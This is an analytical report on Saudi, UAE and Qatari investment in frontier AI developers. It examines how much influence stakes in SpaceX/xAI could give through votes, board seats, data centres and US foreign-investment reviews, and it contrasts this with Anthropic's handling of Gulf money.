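The Saudi state's known investment in frontier AI depends on a single developer, while funds from the UAE and Qatar have invested in several. MGX, which G42 and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala launched in 2024, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Semafor judged on 1 June that the UAE had the greatest private-market exposure to the AI race of any Gulf state, but this was before PIF's SpaceX holding appeared in a filing. The AI part of that holding was worth at least $4.7 billion by the earlier estimate. *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (Bloomberg, 2026) put one planned MGX investment at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the reported figures for MGX are too incomplete to show which country has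 more money in frontier AI.

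## What influence the stakes can give over an AI developer

The Saudi investors can't outvote Musk at SpaceX, so any influence they have over xAI would have to come from inside information, money SpaceX still needs, or SpaceX's business in Saudi Arabia.

### Votes

SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public and the Saudi investors own, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's draft prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), puts Musk's share of the votes before the listing at 85.1%, counting options he had not yet exercised. Orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026) reports that the final prospectus put his share after the listing at 82.3%, counting the extra shares that the banks bought.

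Musk owns 91.6% of SpaceX's Class B shares, whose holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is currently five of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has a majority of those votes too. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, as Ervine (2026) noted in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal*. A Saudi investor could not buy Class B shares, because SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities, and existing ones generally turn into Class A when their owner sells.

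The Saudi holders' percentages below are calculated from the share counts in the draft prospectus plus the banks' extra shares. The last row uses the earlier estimates for the prince and HUMAIN, and is based on the assumption that PIF's filing leaves out HUMAIN's shares.

| Holder | Votes | Percentage of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | 53.0 billion | 82.3% |
| PIF | 154 million | 0.24% |
| Kingdom Holding | 42 million | 0.07% |
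| PIF and Kingdom Holding together | 197 million | 0.31% |
| The same two, plus Prince Alwaleed and HUMAIN | 261 million | 0.41% |

PIF and Kingdom Holding together own about 1.5% of SpaceX but hold only about 0.3% of the votes. Even if every other shareholder except Musk voted with them, the group would have less than 18% of the votes.

Their other shareholder rights are also weak. Under SpaceX's bylaws, an investor or group needs 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to put most kinds of proposal to a shareholder meeting or to sue directors on the company's behalf. The four Saudi holders together have about 2%. SpaceX expects someone to challenge the proposal rule in court eventually, but a successful challenge would give small shareholders more of a say without increasing their votes.

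Much larger investors have failed to change this structure. Three days before trading began, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds manage about $5.2 trillion, wrote to SpaceX asking for one vote per share, or at least an end to the extra votes within seven years (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). SpaceX listed with the two classes intact. PIF might have had more success negotiating a large purchase in private, but none of the published share terms favour it.

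### Board seats and inside information

No SpaceX director has a stated Saudi tie. Investors with someone on the board tend to have been shareholders longer or to own more. Antonio Gracias, a director since 2010, runs the private equity firm Valor, whose funds hold about 503 million shares, more than three times as many as PIF.

SpaceX's prospectus has to name the company's directors, but it would not necessarily name a Saudi board observer, who would attend meetings without voting. Randy Glein of the venture firm DFJ Growth was an observer from 2009, and the prospectus mentions this in his biography because he became a director in February 2026. The prospectus also describes business dealings only with directors, executives and owners of more than 5%, and every Saudi holder is well below that. The absence of a Saudi name is therefore good evidence that there is no Saudi director, but weak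 evidence that no Saudi investor has an observer seat or a private agreement to receive information.

Such agreements have a precedent. In November 2022 the Washington Post reported that investors who put at least $250 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter were to receive confidential company information that smaller investors would not. Prince Alwaleed's holding far exceeded that amount. It is not publicly known what he received, or whether any such right survived the two mergers.

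Now that SpaceX is listed, US securities rules generally bar it from giving important unpublished information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. Export controls also require SpaceX to get permission before sharing controlled rocket and satellite technology with foreigners. The prospectus discusses these controls mainly in connection with launches and satellites, so they offer less assurance that information about Grok is protected.

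HUMAIN has a more plausible route to technical knowledge through the data centres it plans with xAI. A data centre's operator controls the building and the power supply, and may handle the machines that run a model. How much the operator could learn would depend on encryption, who holds the keys and whose staff enter the building. HUMAIN and xAI have not published any of these terms.

### Capital, data centres and customers

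An investor can also have influence because a company expects to need its money again. xAI was more exposed to this influence as a private company than SpaceX is now. HUMAIN supplied 15% of xAI's last funding round. Even if PIF bought $5 billion of shares in the SpaceX listing, which is unconfirmed, it supplied only about 6% of the $86 billion raised.

SpaceX will probably need more capital. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had already committed more than three-quarters of its listing proceeds to repaying debts and buying radio spectrum, leaving less than $18 billion for AI infrastructure. But as a listed company, SpaceX can sell shares or bonds to investors worldwide. PIF would gain real bargaining power only if SpaceX needed a very large sum quickly and most other buyers had withdrawn.

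PIF could instead threaten to sell. Its 154 million shares equal about a quarter of the number SpaceX sold in the listing, so a rapid sale could depress the price. That would hurt SpaceX because it would have to issue more shares when it pays for acquisitions in stock, as it planned to do for Anysphere. But PIF would also get less for its own shares, and it couldn't repeat the threat once it had sold them.

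Going by the dates alone, the draft lock-up terms that the Council of Institutional Investors described let most existing owners sell up to 41% of their shares by the end of September, but PIF had not reduced its holding by then. PIF may be one of the large investors that accepted a lock-up of more than a year.

Data centres on Saudi soil could give the state more leverage than its shares do. Brazil needed no shares in Starlink or X to put pressure on Musk through a company's local assets. In August 2024 its Supreme Court froze the Brazilian finances of SpaceX's Starlink over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. X later complied with the court's orders, and Brazil lifted its ban on the platform that October.

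Saudi Arabia could put similar pressure on xAI if Grok came to depend on computers there, which it doesn't appear to do now. SpaceX lists its main AI data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, and there is no confirmed construction for xAI in the kingdom. Losing a site that held a small part of xAI's computing capacity would be costly, but xAI could move the work elsewhere.

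The Saudi state can also be a customer. If government bodies adopt Grok, they could ask for changes to how it answers questions about the royal family or religion, and could cancel their contracts if xAI refused. SpaceX does not publish its Saudi revenue, so it is hard to judge how much influence this would give the state. US federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, so the company has a strong reason to avoid any Saudi deal that would put its federal contracts at risk.

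### Access through Twitter's staff

The best-documented case of Saudi access to one of these companies came through an employee rather than shares. In August 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors showed that he had taken a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars from a Saudi official and looked up private information about critics of the Saudi government.

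US prosecutors also charged Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, with looking up data from thousands of accounts in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia that year and has not stood trial.

Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding owned Twitter shares at the time, but the prosecution's case did not rest on their investment. The two employees could open user records because their jobs, unlike a shareholding, gave them access to Twitter's internal systems. A state that wanted an AI developer's model files or user conversations could also recruit staff without owning any of the company. Restricting and logging employees' access protects against this better than turning away investors.

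### Prince Alwaleed's independence

Prince Alwaleed has legal control of Kingdom Holding, because PIF holds a minority stake and can't outvote him. His Twitter investment did not begin as a PIF project. He first invested long before Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince, and he agreed to keep his shares under Musk's ownership shortly before PIF announced in May 2022 its purchase of Kingdom Holding shares.

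The Saudi state has power over Prince Alwaleed that does not depend on company law. In November 2017 the authorities detained him at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, along with other princes, ministers and businessmen, in what the government called an anti-corruption campaign. The crown prince headed the committee behind the arrests. The authorities released Prince Alwaleed in January 2018, after nearly three months. He denied wrongdoing and said he had reached an understanding with the government, but kept the terms confidential.

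There is no public evidence that the government has ever told him how to use his shares in Twitter, xAI or SpaceX, but he would have good reason to comply if it did. It makes sense to treat his investments as private when asking who profits from them, and as open to state pressure when assessing security risks. He has too few SpaceX votes for that pressure to matter much in a shareholder vote, but it would matter more if he had access to confidential information.

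### CFIUS and FOCI

CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risk, can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president order an investor to sell. No stake is small enough to exempt an investor automatically. CFIUS can review any investment that gives a foreigner control of a US business, and a minority stake can count as control if it comes with power over important decisions.

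A stake without control can also fall under review if the business works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. In that case the investor must also receive at least one of these rights:

- a board or observer seat, or the right to nominate someone to one
- access to non-public technical information
- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

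Someone who buys a small number of shares on the stock exchange normally gets none of these. HUMAIN's investment is harder to classify because HUMAIN bought into xAI while the company was private, and the terms are unpublished. xAI also owned X, which holds personal data on a very large number of people. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether it looked at the deal.

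The Saudi stake in Twitter drew calls for a review in 2022. Senator Chris Murphy asked CFIUS on 31 October to investigate it, and President Biden said in November that Musk's ties with other countries were worth looking at. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who chaired CFIUS, first said she saw no basis for a review, then said she had misspoken. No formal review became public, and the prince and Kingdom Holding kept their shares. Both had been shareholders for years, which weakened the critics' case. The stronger argument for a review was that Twitter might give them information as a private company that it had not given them as a listed one.

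The US government tests contractors that handle classified work for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) for as long as they hold a security clearance. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. SpaceX disclosed that it has to maintain FOCI safeguards agreed with the Department of War, but did not name the foreign owners that concern the department. These safeguards protect classified work, and there is no sign that they cover Grok as a whole.

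Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim raised foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 5 February 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They cited reports that Chinese investors had bought SpaceX shares through offshore entities, and asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed the company. The letter does not concern Saudi money.

The letter helps show what the listing changed. As a private company, SpaceX could choose its shareholders, and in 2021 it cancelled a $50 million investment by a Chinese company after the deal became public. Now anyone with a brokerage account can generally buy Class A shares, and the prospectus's description of them includes no cap on foreign ownership. Any one foreign investor is therefore less important to SpaceX, but the company is also less able to keep one out.

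### Anthropic's refusal and reversal

Unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic ruled out Saudi investors in 2024 on national security grounds (*Middle Eastern funds are plowing billions of dollars into hottest AI startups*, carried by NBC New York). Semafor later described the original refusal as partly moral and as covering the whole Gulf, but it seems to have been narrower in practice, because Abu Dhabi's Mubadala had already invested in Anthropic by the time of the CNBC report.

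In July 2025 Wired published parts of a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and worried that investors who might fund later rounds would gain "soft power" over the company. In response, he proposed taking purely financial investments and refusing other demands, such as putting large data centres in the region.

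Anthropic has since accepted money from both countries, including from MGX, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. If close ties to a foreign security service disqualified an investor, Anthropic would have had grounds to refuse MGX too. The company has not publicly said whether it would still treat Saudi money differently, or why.

Amodei's concern about leverage is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on how much of the next round a Gulf investor might supply. The only planned MGX investment with a reported size would have made up less than 5% of Anthropic's round, and other investors could probably have replaced that money. xAI went further than Amodei wanted to go, because HUMAIN became both a shareholder and a data-centre partner, so in a dispute it could withhold computing capacity as well as future funding.

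If Gulf funds supply only a few percent of a round, a developer loses little capital by turning them down. A share large enough that refusing it would leave the developer short of capital also gives the funds bargaining power. xAI aimed to raise $15 billion in the round that HUMAIN joined and raised $20 billion, so it would have passed its target without HUMAIN's $3 billion.

Anthropic's record is a less clear test because it took other Gulf money. Still, it raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, higher than its rivals', with no known Saudi shareholder. Refusing Saudi money has not visibly hurt Anthropic while other investors have been eager to buy. It could hurt in a downturn, when Anthropic would still have very large computing bills and a state fund might be one of the few investors willing to put in a large sum.
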